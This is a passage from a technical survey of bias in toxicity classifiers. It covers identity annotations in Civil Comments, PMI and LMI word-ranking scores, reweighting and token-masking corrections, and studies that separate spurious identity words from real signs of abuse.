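A ranking like this finds plurals, misspellings and slang that nobody thought to list, and it can find "same-sex marriage" if the researcher also counts word pairs. It also finds words for topics that people discuss in connection with a group, such as "guns" in comments about mental illness. No author of an identity-term list would include these words, but they can affect a classifier, as "mosques" affected Kennedy's. Because the ratio measures a word's link with the group and not with toxicity, the researcher must check which words cause a classifier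 to flag harmless comments.

Counting only within toxic comments is riskier because, as *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out, a toxic comment can mention a group without attacking it. For example, a comment that calls a politician an idiot for banning Muslim immigrants is toxic and mentions Muslims, so "idiot" would count as a word associated with Muslims. The study also dropped comments that mention two groups in the same category, such as men and women, to avoid counting them twice. The same filter would make derived word lists cleaner, though it would not separate religion from sexual orientation in comments about churches and gay marriage.

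The method cannot find bias-sensitive words that have nothing to do with identity. "Football" might turn up under "male", but only by accident.

### Groups with too few comments

The attributes include only the groups on Jigsaw's list. Dixon's 50 terms include nationalities and age groups, but Civil Comments has no attribute for either. The "other" options cover some of the remaining groups without naming them, so a researcher can't tell whether "other religion" refers to Sikhs or Scientologists. The Jigsaw team chose the options to balance coverage against annotators' accuracy and the need for enough examples of each group.

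Even so, several groups appear in few comments. The team counted 53,429 comments that mention women, but only 2,499 that mention transgender people and 1,291 that mention heterosexual people. Vaidya and colleagues used only nine of the 24 attributes. They left out "bisexual" and "transgender", although they name both among the identities with a high false positive rate, and they kept only one of the four disability attributes. Their analysis again omits deaf and blind people, whom Dixon's list covers.

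*WILDS* (2020), a set of ten benchmarks for models that face different data in use than in training, includes a widely used version of Civil Comments. This version contains all 448,000 identity-annotated comments and tracks mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. "LGBTQ" is not one of the original attributes, so it must combine several of them, and "other religions" presumably does too.

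The list is probably short because of how the benchmark scores a classifier. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that the benchmark splits the comments for each identity into toxic and harmless, which gives 16 groups, and uses the lowest accuracy among them as the final score. A tiny group could have the lowest accuracy by chance. Going by the Jigsaw team's figures, the test set would contain only about 100 toxic comments that mention heterosexual people, and an accuracy of 56% measured on 100 comments has a standard error of about five percentage points. However, size cannot explain every choice. Vaidya and colleagues counted 6,218 comments that mention mental illness, not far below the 7,669 that mention Jews, but the benchmark has no disability group.

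Standard training of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, gave an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% in the worst group. A training method that focuses on the group with the highest error raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. By 2022 a small version of the language model mT5 had reached 81.8%, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). Worst-group accuracy can be low because a classifier flags harmless comments about Muslims, for example, or because it misses toxic ones, so a low score is weaker evidence of over-flagging than a low BPSN AUC.

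More than three-quarters of the two million comments have no identity annotations, and their identity attributes are blank in the released files. A blank means that annotators were not asked which identities the comment mentions. If a researcher reads it as "mentions no group", thousands of comments about Muslims or gay people are counted as background comments, which should not mention the group being studied. This makes comparisons between the group and the background less reliable.

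### What counts as a mention

Annotation guidelines differ on what counts as mentioning an identity. The guidelines in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) count gendered pronouns and proper names as implicit references to a group, while Klu and Sethi told their annotators to mark neither. "She was a good mayor" therefore mentions women only under the first rule. The speech guidelines also specify that a remark about all religions does not mention any particular one, and that "lesbian" alone does not count as a mention of gender. The annotators agreed on some of these refinements only after discussing examples.

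Klu and Sethi's annotators often disagreed, though not necessarily because they were careless. They had to find the relevant words themselves, which is harder than answering Jigsaw's questions about a whole comment. But Klu and Sethi also noticed incorrect identity labels in Civil Comments itself.

*WILDS* stresses that the identity attributes concern people whom a comment mentions, so a result for the "Black" attribute does not show whether a classifier treats Black commenters fairly. Users of the data sometimes misread the attributes. For example, *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes them as the gender, race and religion of the comments' authors, although the archive contains no user IDs.

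The toxicity labels matter just as much, since every AUC in this section depends on them. The Jigsaw team states that its measures assume reliable labels, but more recent work gives reason to doubt that one set of annotators can supply them. In *ModelCitizens*, annotators from outside a group rated posts differently from its members, and non-Black annotators were more likely than Black annotators to call content about Black people extremely harmful. If the same holds for Civil Comments, members of a group would tolerate some of the comments about them that are labeled toxic, and a classifier that copies those labels would look unbiased.

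### Replacing annotators with software

Klu and Sethi's annotators took about 82 seconds per judgement without help, and about 45 seconds when software highlighted candidate words first. At the slower pace, five people per comment would need about 51,000 working hours to annotate 448,000 comments, although Jigsaw's simpler questions probably took less time.

Software can also do all of the annotation. Klu and Sethi compared the human labels in Civil Comments with the output of several automatic detectors, including exact matching against their own list and a recogniser they trained on the corpus. In the table, a false alarm is a group that the software detected but the annotators did not mark.

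| Category | List matching: false alarms | List matching: misses | Trained recogniser: false alarms | Trained recogniser: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, nationality, ethnicity | 4,523 | 27 | 3,421 | 38 |
| Religion | 206 | 804 | 193 | 1,217 |
| Gender and sexuality | 2,511 | 125 | 2,185 | 131 |

The small number of misses outside religion is surprising. It suggests that few comments in this corpus refer to a group without using any word from a very long list, as the same-sex marriage example does. If so, human readers improve on such a list mainly by rejecting false matches like "black ice". Some of the false alarms are not detector errors, however. Klu and Sethi's list includes nationalities, but Jigsaw's annotators had no option for them, so a comment about Canadians could count as a false alarm even when the detector was right.

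The trained recogniser still depends on the list. Because some human labels were incorrect, Klu and Sethi trained it only on labels where the annotators and list matching agreed. This removed annotators' mistakes, but it also removed mentions that annotators had recognised and that were not in the list, so the recogniser had little chance to learn them. They also accepted a detection only if it matched an entry in the list. A researcher who replaces annotators with such a detector gets faster and more consistent labels, but loses most of the ability to find unlisted mentions.

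Klu and Sethi asked annotators to rate the toxicity of comments, using software with a list of identity terms to show them which groups each comment mentioned. Agreement rose by about 10%, and by 14% when the annotators were also shown whether each term was neutral or pejorative. Klu and Sethi warn that such hints may bias the ratings, and a classifier trained on those ratings could then learn the list author's view of which words are offensive.

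Identity annotations may no longer be necessary for training. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) corrected their classifier without any demographic annotation and matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of a method that uses hand-labelled groups. They still needed the human identity labels in the test set to measure that accuracy.

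## Scoring words by local mutual information with the toxic label

Wiegand and colleagues found the word "commentator" by scoring every word in the football tweets for how strongly it is associated with abuse. A hand-written list of identity terms would never have included it, and annotators labeling the groups in a comment would not have marked it either. Scoring words requires only the texts and their toxicity labels. The two common scores, pointwise mutual information (PMI) and local mutual information (LMI), use the same counts but can rank words in opposite orders.

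### From counts to scores

For a word w and a label c, such as "toxic", a researcher counts how often w occurs in the dataset and how often it occurs in texts with that label. These counts give three probabilities:

p(c|w) = count(w,c) / count(w)

p(c) = count(c) / N

p(w,c) = count(w,c) / N

Here N is the number of word occurrences in the whole dataset, and count(c) is the number in texts with label c. The scores are

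PMI(w,c) = log [p(c|w) / p(c)]

LMI(w,c) = p(w,c) × log [p(c|w) / p(c)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the share of a word's occurrences that fall in toxic texts with the same share for all words. It is zero if the shares are equal and negative if the word's share is lower. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint probability of the word and the toxic label, so a common word can score high even if its share is only slightly above that for all words.

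Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 word occurrences, 10% of them in toxic comments. The table shows the scores of three invented words, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Word | Occurrences | In toxic comments | PMI | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 20,000 | 2,600 | 0.26 | 682 |
| muslim | 200 | 80 | 1.39 | 111 |
| a rare misspelled insult | 5 | 5 | 2.30 | 12 |

For "muslim", the toxic share is 80/200 = 0.4, so PMI is ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 and LMI is 0.00008 × 1.39 = 0.000111.

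PMI ranks the insult first based on only five occurrences. A word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, would get the same maximum score of 2.30, and about one in ten one-off words would do so by chance. LMI avoids this problem but ranks "you" first, although only 13% of that word's occurrences are in toxic comments. Neither score ranks "muslim" first, though it is the word a researcher looking for bias would most want to find.

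LMI gets its name from mutual information, which measures how much a word tells a reader, on average, about the label. Adding up LMI over all words and labels gives exactly this quantity:

I = Σ p(w,c) × log [p(c|w) / p(c)], summed over all words w and labels c

A word's LMI with the toxic label is therefore only part of its total contribution. "You" is slightly rarer than expected in harmless comments, so its LMI with the non-toxic label is −590 millionths. This brings its total to 92 millionths, compared with 62 for "muslim" and 12 for the insult. The order stays the same, but the score for "you" is now about 1.5 times that for "muslim", down from six times.

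The reversal also happens with real words. The ratios Dixon's team reported for identity terms in Wikipedia comments are PMI before the logarithm, because a word twice as common in toxic comments as overall also has twice the usual toxic share. PMI therefore ranks "lesbian" (a ratio of 2.5) above "muslim" (2.0) and "white" (1.3). LMI reverses this order because nine times as many toxic comments contained "white" as "lesbian". "Bisexual" has a negative score on both measures.

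### Giving frequency less weight

A newer score tries to find a middle way. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, replaced the joint probability in LMI with the logarithm of the count:

LF-LMI(w,c) = log count(w,c) × log [p(c|w) / p(c)]

With this log-frequency LMI, the identity term "muslim" now ranks first in the invented dataset at 6.07, followed by the insult at 3.71 and "you" at 2.06.

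Román Jaimes tested the score in December 2025 on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, not on toxicity data. Each example pairs a scene description with a second sentence, and a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the description, contradicts it or does neither. Standard LMI ranked "in the" as the two-word phrase most associated with contradictions. It occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions, when a third would be expected. Log-frequency LMI ranked "nobody is" first, with 1,784 occurrences, all in contradictions. Five of its top 15 phrases contained "no" or "nobody", compared with one in the standard list, and the two lists shared only six phrases.

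On toxicity data, the new score would probably rank phrases like "you are" lower and moderately common identity terms higher. But its ranking depends on the size of the dataset. If the invented dataset were 20 times as large with the same proportions, the insult would occur 100 times and overtake "muslim". As a dataset grows, the ranking approaches that of PMI, because the differences between the logarithms of the counts matter less.

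There is also little evidence that the new ranking leads to better corrections. Román Jaimes used it to choose examples for extra training, and the share of test pairs in which the model got both examples right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The paper does not compare this with training on examples chosen by standard LMI, which might have worked just as well.

### From word pairs to fact-checking

LMI comes from research on collocations, which are words that tend to occur together. Later papers on dataset bias take it from Stefan Evert's 2005 dissertation on the subject. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used it to link phrases with labels in FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A BERT model that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always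 choosing one label.

The two-word phrase with the highest LMI for refuted claims was "did not", followed by "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". These phrases probably ranked highly because crowdworkers wrote false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. Schuster and colleagues preferred LMI to the simple share p(c|w) because ranking by that share favours rare phrases. But LMI can rank a common phrase highly even when it is only weakly associated with the label. "To be" came eighth, ahead of "unable to" in ninth, although evidence refuted only 50% of the claims with "to be" and 88% of those with "unable to".

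To check whether these associations were accidents of the training data, they recalculated them on a separate part of FEVER. The negations kept their strong link with refuted claims. But the top ten phrases for "not enough information" included "wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice", none of which occurred in the other part. Researchers could use the same check on a toxicity dataset to find words that score high because of a single thread or news event.

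#### Changing the weight of each example

The same paper introduced a correction that researchers later applied to hate speech. It leaves the texts unchanged but gives some of them more influence in training. Each text i gets an extra weight αᵢ of zero or more. For a phrase w, the bias towards label c is then the weighted share of texts containing w that have this label:

b(w,c) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over texts with w and label c / Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all texts with w

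Suppose eight of the ten tweets containing a phrase are labelled racist, so the bias is 0.8. If the two harmless tweets each get an extra weight of 3, the bias falls to 8/(8 + 2 × 4) = 0.5. A computer searches for weights that reduce the bias of all phrases at once, by minimising

Σ max b(w,c) + λ‖α‖

The sum is over all phrases, the maximum is over the labels, and the second term penalizes large weights. Training multiplies the error on each text by 1 + αᵢ.

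After this step, the refuted share of claims with "did not" fell from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third expected if the three labels were evenly split. Schuster and colleagues then tested BERT on pairs for which they had written matching claims and evidence, so that every phrase appeared equally often with both labels. The correction raised accuracy on these pairs from 58.3% to 61.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. On the ordinary test data, it lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.6%.

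If a phrase occurs only in abusive texts, its bias is 1 whatever the weights, because there are no harmless texts to balance it. In the football tweets, "announcer" comes close to this. Adjusting the weights would make the classifier depend on the few harmless tweets that contain the word, so collecting more of them would work better.

### Phrases associated with racism, sexism and hate

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, applied both the score and the correction to two Twitter toxicity datasets. The first combines the Waseem and Hovy tweets with a smaller set that Waseem had collected in the same way. Of its 19,697 tweets, 10.7% are labelled racist and 21.2% sexist. The second, by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, has 24,783 tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon. Annotators labelled 5.8% of these as hate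 and 77.4% as offensive but not hate.

For each abusive label, Mozafari and colleagues listed the 20 two-word phrases with the highest LMI. The phrases for racism contained words like "islam" and "muslims", and those for sexism contained "women", "feminism" and "sexist". In the Davidson data, the phrases for hate contained "queer" as well as slurs against Black and gay people, and those for offensive tweets contained vulgar words for women. High-LMI phrases can therefore contain either neutral group names or slurs, and separating the two takes another step. Ramponi and Tonelli later added such a step for words ranked by PMI.

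The paper's formula for LMI correctly uses the joint probability p(w,c), but the text below it mistakenly calls count(w,c)/N "p(w|c)", the probability of the phrase given the label. p(w|c) is count(w,c)/count(c). Using it instead would keep the order of phrases within each label, but the scores would be about 17 times too large for hate and only 1.3 times too large for offensive tweets, so phrases from the two labels would no longer be comparable.

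#### Did the ranking guide the correction?

Mozafari and colleagues used the LMI ranking to describe the bias. They say their correction reduces the influence of phrases that are highly correlated with a label, but according to their formulas, it does not use the LMI lists. They adopted Schuster's method, which sums over every two-word phrase in the training data, so the weights would have been the same without the ranking.

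In the correction's sum, a phrase that occurs three times counts as much as one that occurs 3,000 times, whereas LMI would favour the more common phrase. The correction's results are therefore evidence about reweighting tweets, not about choosing words by LMI.

#### Tweets in African American English

To measure racial bias, Mozafari and colleagues used a collection of tweets from outside their datasets. A language model, built with the help of census data on the places people tweeted from, estimates how closely each tweet in the collection matches the language of different groups. They drew 10,000 tweets that closely match African American English and 10,000 that match the English of white Americans. They then averaged the probabilities that BERT classifiers gave to each abusive label, before and after the correction. The table shows their averages, with ratios that they calculated before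 rounding.

| Training data and label | Black-aligned, before | White-aligned, before | Ratio, before | Black-aligned, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem: racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 |
| Waseem: sexism | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Davidson: hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Davidson: offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 |

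All four ratios fell, and Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the correction reduced racial bias. This seems right for the Davidson data. The gap between the groups in the share of tweets given either abusive label shrank from about 25 percentage points to 10, mainly because the classifier labeled far fewer tweets in African American English as offensive.

In the Waseem data, by contrast, the total probability of an abusive label for tweets in African American English rose from 21% to 26% after the correction, and the gap between the groups grew slightly, from 15 to 16 points. The figure for racism fell sharply, from 10.6 to 3.7, but the classifier rarely used that label for either group. The much more common label, sexism, became more likely for both. A website using this classifier would probably have hidden more tweets by Black users after the correction.

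The test also has no toxicity labels, so it cannot separate false positives from real abuse. Part of the gap comes from vocabulary. A spelling of the N-word that many Black speakers use in ordinary conversation was 30 times as common in the first group of tweets as in the second, and "bitch" was five times as common. The test also barely covers the words that LMI found for racism. Most of the racist tweets in the Waseem data attack Muslims, so the important issue there is how the classifier treats harmless tweets about Islam, which a comparison of two dialects does not measure.

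On test tweets from the original datasets, F1 fell from 81 to 78 for the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 for the Davidson data. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the drop to the test tweets having the same skew as the training tweets, which is plausible given Wiegand's results with the football tweets. But the Davidson phrases include real slurs, so the classifier may also have become worse at recognising abuse. The F1 scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

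### Using PMI to check how a dataset was collected

Besides the football words, the top ten that Wiegand and colleagues found with PMI in the Waseem and Hovy tweets included "mankind", "outlaw" and "driver". They found similarly odd words in two other datasets whose makers had targeted particular topics. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the strongest signs of abuse, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in that dataset were in abusive posts, while only 14% of all posts were abusive, which gives the word a PMI of about 1.7. In a collection of Facebook posts, even common Arabic first names such as "Nahid" were strongly associated with abuse.

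Researchers still have to judge which of the ranked words are harmless. Wiegand and colleagues read the top 100 for the Waseem and Hovy tweets and picked out the 25 topic words that seemed to have no connection with abuse. They call the cut-off of 100 arbitrary and expect more such words further down. Deleting the 17 query words instead lowered F1 by about four points, less than deleting the topic words did, so a researcher who checked only the query words would have missed much of the skew.

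If a dataset has only a few suspicious words, they recommend collecting more random posts that contain those words, much as Dixon's team added Wikipedia passages for terms on its list.

Wiegand's and Mozafari's teams studied largely the same tweets but highlighted different words. Wiegand's team used PMI and found "commentator" and "announcer", while Mozafari's team used LMI and found phrases for sexism that featured the much more general words "women" and "feminism". The different scores are probably one reason. Wiegand's team also ranked single words and merged racism and sexism into one label, whereas Mozafari's team ranked phrases and kept the labels apart.

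### Choices that change a ranking

Schuster's and Mozafari's formulas count every occurrence, so one person can raise a word's score by repeating it. Suppose that 40 of the 80 toxic occurrences of "muslim" in the invented dataset come from a single comment, and that every other comment containing the word uses it once. The word then appears in 41 toxic comments and 120 harmless ones. If 10% of comments are toxic, counting comments instead of occurrences lowers its PMI from 1.39 to 0.93. Counting comments does not help when one person posts the same thing repeatedly, like the account behind nearly all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

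All the counts must use the same unit, whether comments or words. If toxic comments make up 10% of comments but are half as long as the others, they contain about 5% of the words. Comparing the share of a word's occurrences that are in toxic comments with the 10% of comments that are toxic would then give a neutral word a PMI of −0.64 instead of 0.

**Minimum frequency.** PMI is hardly usable without a minimum word frequency, because every word that occurs only in abusive texts gets the same top score. Wiegand and colleagues presumably dropped rare words, since their top ten contains no typos or one-off names. *AmbiFC* (2021), which presents a fact-checking dataset, calculates LMI only for two-word phrases that occur more than 50 times. In the invented dataset, the same threshold would remove the misspelled insult and leave "muslim" with the highest PMI.

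The same rule can remove the names of small groups. Based on figures from Dixon's team, only about 38 of the Wikipedia comments contained "bisexual". A minimum of 50 comments would have excluded the word from the ranking, whatever its score.

Schuster and colleagues chose two-word phrases because they are easier to understand than single words. Phrases can also separate uses of a word, such as "black pieces" and "black people", but they divide the word's count among them. If the 200 occurrences of "muslim" were spread evenly over 40 different phrases, each phrase would have an LMI of about 3 millionths, compared with 111 millionths for the single word, and none would rank near the top. A common phrase like "you are" is affected much less.

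How the text is prepared also affects which phrases rank highest. For supported claims in FEVER, Schuster's top phrases include "united states", "at least" and "won award". *FaVIQ* (2021), which introduced another fact-checking dataset, repeated the analysis and got "is a", "a film" and "of the". Schuster's team seems to have removed some small words first, since its lists include odd phrases such as "incapable being", though the two analyses may also have used different parts of the data. The pattern for refuted claims is more reliable, because both lists consist largely of negative phrases. Mozafari and colleagues kept small words and split hashtags, which turned "#notsexist" into the phrase "not sexist".

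A word's PMI with label c is highest when the word occurs only with that label. This maximum is log [1/p(c)], so it is lower for more common labels. In the Davidson data, it is about 2.85 for hate but 0.26 for the offensive label, which covers 77% of tweets. A fixed cut-off of 1 would therefore never select a word for the offensive label, even one that appears only in offensive tweets.

Balancing a dataset also affects PMI and LMI differently. If a researcher randomly removes harmless comments from the invented dataset until half of the words are in toxic comments, the PMI of "muslim" drops from 1.39 to 0.54, but the order of words by PMI stays the same. The LMI of "you" goes from six times that of "muslim" to eight times. For words with closer LMI scores, balancing could change the order.

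These rankings all describe a dataset, but the same formula can describe a classifier. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) identified the words that most raised or lowered a model's confidence in each prediction, then calculated LMI between those words and the predicted label. For film reviews, "great" scored high with positive predictions and "bad" with negative ones, while "not" stood out only among words that lowered confidence. They report similar results on other datasets, including toxic Wikipedia comments. Used this way, LMI favours words that often influence the model over words that are merely common in toxic texts, but it requires a trained classifier.

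## Separating identity words from real signs of abuse among high-scoring words

Any word that appears unusually often in toxic texts gets a high PMI, whatever the reason. People use slurs to abuse others, name groups when they attack them, and use a website's jargon in everything they post. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) ranked the words in a collection of tweets by PMI with the "hateful" label. The top ten included a piece of a racial slur, "hate", "idiot", "trump", "people" and "rt", which marks a retweet. Hiding all ten from a classifier would also hide the slur, which the classifier needs, so someone has to separate the real signs of abuse from the other words first.

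### Neutral names, slurs and swear words

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted words that often trigger toxicity classifiers into three categories. The first holds neutral names for minorities, such as "gay", "female" and "muslim", which the researchers found with 26 search patterns. The second holds possibly offensive names for minorities. It includes slurs, some of which members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility. The third holds swear words that don't refer to any group. Zhou and colleagues did the sorting by hand and acknowledge that it is subjective.

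The researchers applied the categories to 86,000 tweets collected by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues, 32,000 of them toxic, and tried several ways of making a classifier rely less on the listed words. In one, they trained the classifier together with a simple model that only counts those words. The simple model accounts for whatever the words can predict, so the main classifier has less need to learn it. They then discarded the simple model. In another, they trained only on the third of the tweets that had been hardest for a classifier to learn.

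| Words in the tweet | Correlation with toxic label | False positives, uncorrected | False positives, trained with word-counting model | False positives, trained on hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral names for minorities | 0.04 | 10.2% | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| possibly offensive names | 0.26 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| swear words | 0.67 | 64.7% | 44.6% | 62.0% |

The word-counting model helped with swear words but not with neutral names, and it lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4%. Training on the hardest third helped with neutral names, hardly changed the result for swear words, and kept accuracy at 94.5%. The figures for possibly offensive names mean little because they fit a test set in which only 14 of the 553 tweets with such names were harmless. The drop from 85.7% to 71.4% would then be a difference of two tweets.

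Zhou and colleagues could not apply the word-counting correction to neutral names alone, because a model given only those names was 63% accurate, about the same as labeling every tweet harmless. When they applied the correction to swear words alone, the false positive rate for neutral names rose to 14.0%.

The correlations also predicted the classifier's errors poorly. Training on the easiest third of the tweets raised the correlation for neutral names from 0.04 to 0.08, but the false positive rate for those names fell to 5.9%.

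Some of the labels were also wrong. Annotators marked one tweet as abusive although its author was only wishing to be less annoying and wrote "I even piss myself off". If annotators label tweets abusive because of a word like this, the word will look like a real sign of abuse in any count based on those labels. Zhou and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on the labels before the classifier, though their evidence comes from correcting labels on tweets in African American English.

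### Authentic and spurious words on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli added a category for words like "football", which are neither offensive nor names of groups and so don't fit Zhou's categories. They call a high-scoring word authentic if it carries information about abuse and spurious if nobody would expect it to. They then divide both kinds by whether the word refers to a minority.

| | Refers to a minority | Does not |
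|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "stupid", "kill", swear words |
| Spurious | "muslim", "women", "gay", "jews" | "people", "country", "illegal", "kids" |

Ramponi and Tonelli took posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and chose datasets whose makers had not relied on keyword searches. Their tweets came from the same collection that Zhou's team used and are largely the same, but the labels differ. Zhou's team counted both abusive and hateful tweets as toxic, whereas Ramponi and Tonelli counted only the 3,937 hateful ones and grouped the abusive tweets with the harmless ones. A swear word is therefore a much weaker sign of Ramponi and Tonelli's label than of Zhou's.

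#### Scoring and averaging

Ramponi and Tonelli scored tokens, the words and word pieces that BERT processes, instead of whole words. This let them judge the "homo" in "homophobia" separately from the rest of the word, but it also filled the rankings with fragments. The plural ending "s" was among the top four tokens on all four platforms.

For each platform they calculated every token's PMI with the hateful label, set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. They then took a logarithm, which reduces the gap between the highest scores and the others, and averaged over the platforms:

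S(t) = (1/4) Σ log₂(1 + PMI(t)), summed over the four platforms

The formula in the paper lacks the 1, presumably by mistake, because no score could be positive without it and the paper reports scores of 0.33 and above.

Averaging scores across platforms favours tokens that are associated with hate on every platform. For example, a token that scores 0.9 on Twitter and 0 elsewhere would average 0.23, while one that scores 0.4 on every platform would average 0.4. This is why "rt", which ranked third on Twitter, dropped out of the overall top ten, while "white", "black", "jews" and "women" stayed in.

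#### Sorting by hand

Two annotators with training in linguistics and experience of work against hate speech reviewed the 200 highest-scoring tokens, all with scores of at least 0.33. For each token, they read five posts containing it and decided whether it was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority. The two answers together determine the token's type. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 and rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some disagreements came from ambiguous fragments, and others from different views of what a word means.

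The annotators agreed on 40 spurious identity tokens and 82 other spurious tokens. The identity tokens include "immigrants", "refugees" and "zionist", which are not among Dixon's 50 terms, but none of them refers to a disability. Of the other 82, 33 are word endings such as "ing" and "ists". Some of the rest are debatable, since "genocide", "racism" and "murdered" are more relevant to hate speech than "yeah".

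#### Removal against masking

Ramponi and Tonelli then trained BERT on each platform's data after either removing the spurious tokens or masking them, which means replacing them all with one placeholder. If "muslims" is removed from a hateful post, the classifier may learn to associate the surrounding words with hate instead. If the word is masked, the classifier can associate the placeholder with hate, and the placeholder never appears in the posts it later classifies. Those posts still contain "muslims", which was in BERT's original training data but never appeared with a hate label.

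The table shows results for classifiers tested on a different platform from the one they were trained on. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain a spurious identity token.

| Change to the training data | Twitter to Stormfront: false positives | Twitter to Stormfront: F1 | Average of all 12 pairs: false positives | Average of all 12 pairs: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.2% | 67.7 | 23.6% | 64.0 |
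| identity tokens removed | 21.7% | 67.0 | 17.2% | 62.6 |
| identity tokens masked | 11.6% | 63.1 | 11.8% | 62.0 |
| other spurious tokens removed | 54.2% | 65.8 | 25.6% | 63.9 |
| other spurious tokens masked | 36.9% | 67.1 | 23.2% | 63.9 |

Masking identity tokens halved the average false positive rate and lowered F1 by two points. It reduced the false positive rate for every combination of training and test data, including the four where both came from the same platform. Removing the tokens was less reliable. It raised the false positive rate on both Reddit and Twitter posts for the classifier trained on Stormfront data. But removal sometimes had the better trade-off. Between Twitter and Stormfront, it nearly halved the false positives and lowered F1 by less than one point, while masking lowered F1 by more than four.

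This is stronger evidence than the perfect score Badjatiya and colleagues got by replacing words with tags, because these test posts kept their original words. But as in Dixon's template test, the false positive rate reflects only the words on the list.

Masking the other spurious tokens changed almost nothing on average, and removing them slightly increased false positives. Ramponi and Tonelli had expected these tokens to affect how well a classifier copes with a new platform, and they conclude that the problem needs more complex methods. Their averaging may partly explain the result. "Rt" and "trump" are the kind of platform-specific words they had in mind, but neither is on the final list, probably because both scored low outside Twitter. The experiment mostly tested word endings and common words like "people", so masking "football" in the Waseem and Hovy tweets might still help.

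#### An artifacts statement for every dataset

Ramponi and Tonelli also propose that anyone who publishes a dataset should include an "artifacts statement" with three parts:

- at least the ten tokens most strongly associated with each label of interest
- the definition of each label
- the method used to calculate the ranking, including how the texts were cleaned and whether duplicates were removed

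Duplicates matter because they inflate the counts. The Twitter collection contained 10,911 of them, and some tweets appeared more than 100 times.

The example statement for the Reddit data ranks "gay" seventh and "women" eighth, among fragments of slurs. Anyone considering the dataset would see the problem before training a classifier. The released code produces the ranking automatically, so the statement takes little work to write. But the template does not include the four types, so readers still have to separate the slurs from the identity words.

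### Replacing the annotators with a tagger

Hand annotation is slow and requires annotators who know the language and the platforms. In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) tried to avoid it. They ranked words by PMI in nine hate speech datasets, then used a named-entity tagger, which marks names in a text, to keep only the words related to identity. They found more than 80 identity words, many of which appeared in several datasets. A footnote mentions that they also inspected the results by hand, so the method is not fully automatic.

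Standard taggers mark the names of people, places, organisations and often nationalities and religions. They would find "Jews" and "Mexican" but usually not "women", "gay" or "refugees", which are ordinary nouns and adjectives. At least a dozen of Ramponi and Tonelli's 40 identity tokens are such words. Zhang and colleagues do treat "women" as an identity word, so either their tagger, which they don't name, has unusual categories or they added such words themselves. A tagger also cannot distinguish neutral names from slurs, so it could mark an ethnic slur as the name of a group. By design, it also discards words like "football" and "announcer", which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge leaving for future work.

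#### Grammar patterns and relative spuriousness

They also looked for longer patterns. They used a program to derive a grammar for each dataset from the texts alone, then calculated which constructions were associated with the hateful label. In one dataset, a group of patterns that included "Trump is" and "ban this world cup" occurred in 557 hateful texts and only 19 others. Of the 180 patterns they examined, 8.8% were absolute expressions such as "all the", 7.2% were hashtags before insults, 6.7% were aggressive actions such as "kill yourself", and 2.8% were phrases in capitals. Most of the remaining patterns had no common theme.

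Some of these patterns are real signs of abuse, so Zhang and colleagues needed a way to pick out the spurious ones. Their score, relative spuriousness, starts from how far a classifier's probability of "hateful" drops when the pattern is taken out of a hateful text:

RS = drop for the classifier trained on this dataset − average drop for classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets

Suppose that removing "Trump is" lowers the probability by 0.40 for the classifier trained on the dataset, but by only 0.05 on average. The score is the difference, 0.35, which is above the chosen threshold of 0.2, so the pattern counts as spurious. Most of the 180 patterns scored below 0.2. They had largely no effect on the classifiers' predictions, even where the association in the data was strong.

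Relative spuriousness detects faults peculiar to one dataset but would miss a fault shared by all nine. If removing "muslim" lowered the probability by 0.50 for one classifier and 0.45 on average, the score would be only 0.05, even though every classifier was badly biased. A slur used on a single forum could get a high score because classifiers trained elsewhere would not recognise it. Zhang and colleagues applied the score only to grammar patterns and treated all their identity words as spurious without scoring them.

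#### Results on nine datasets

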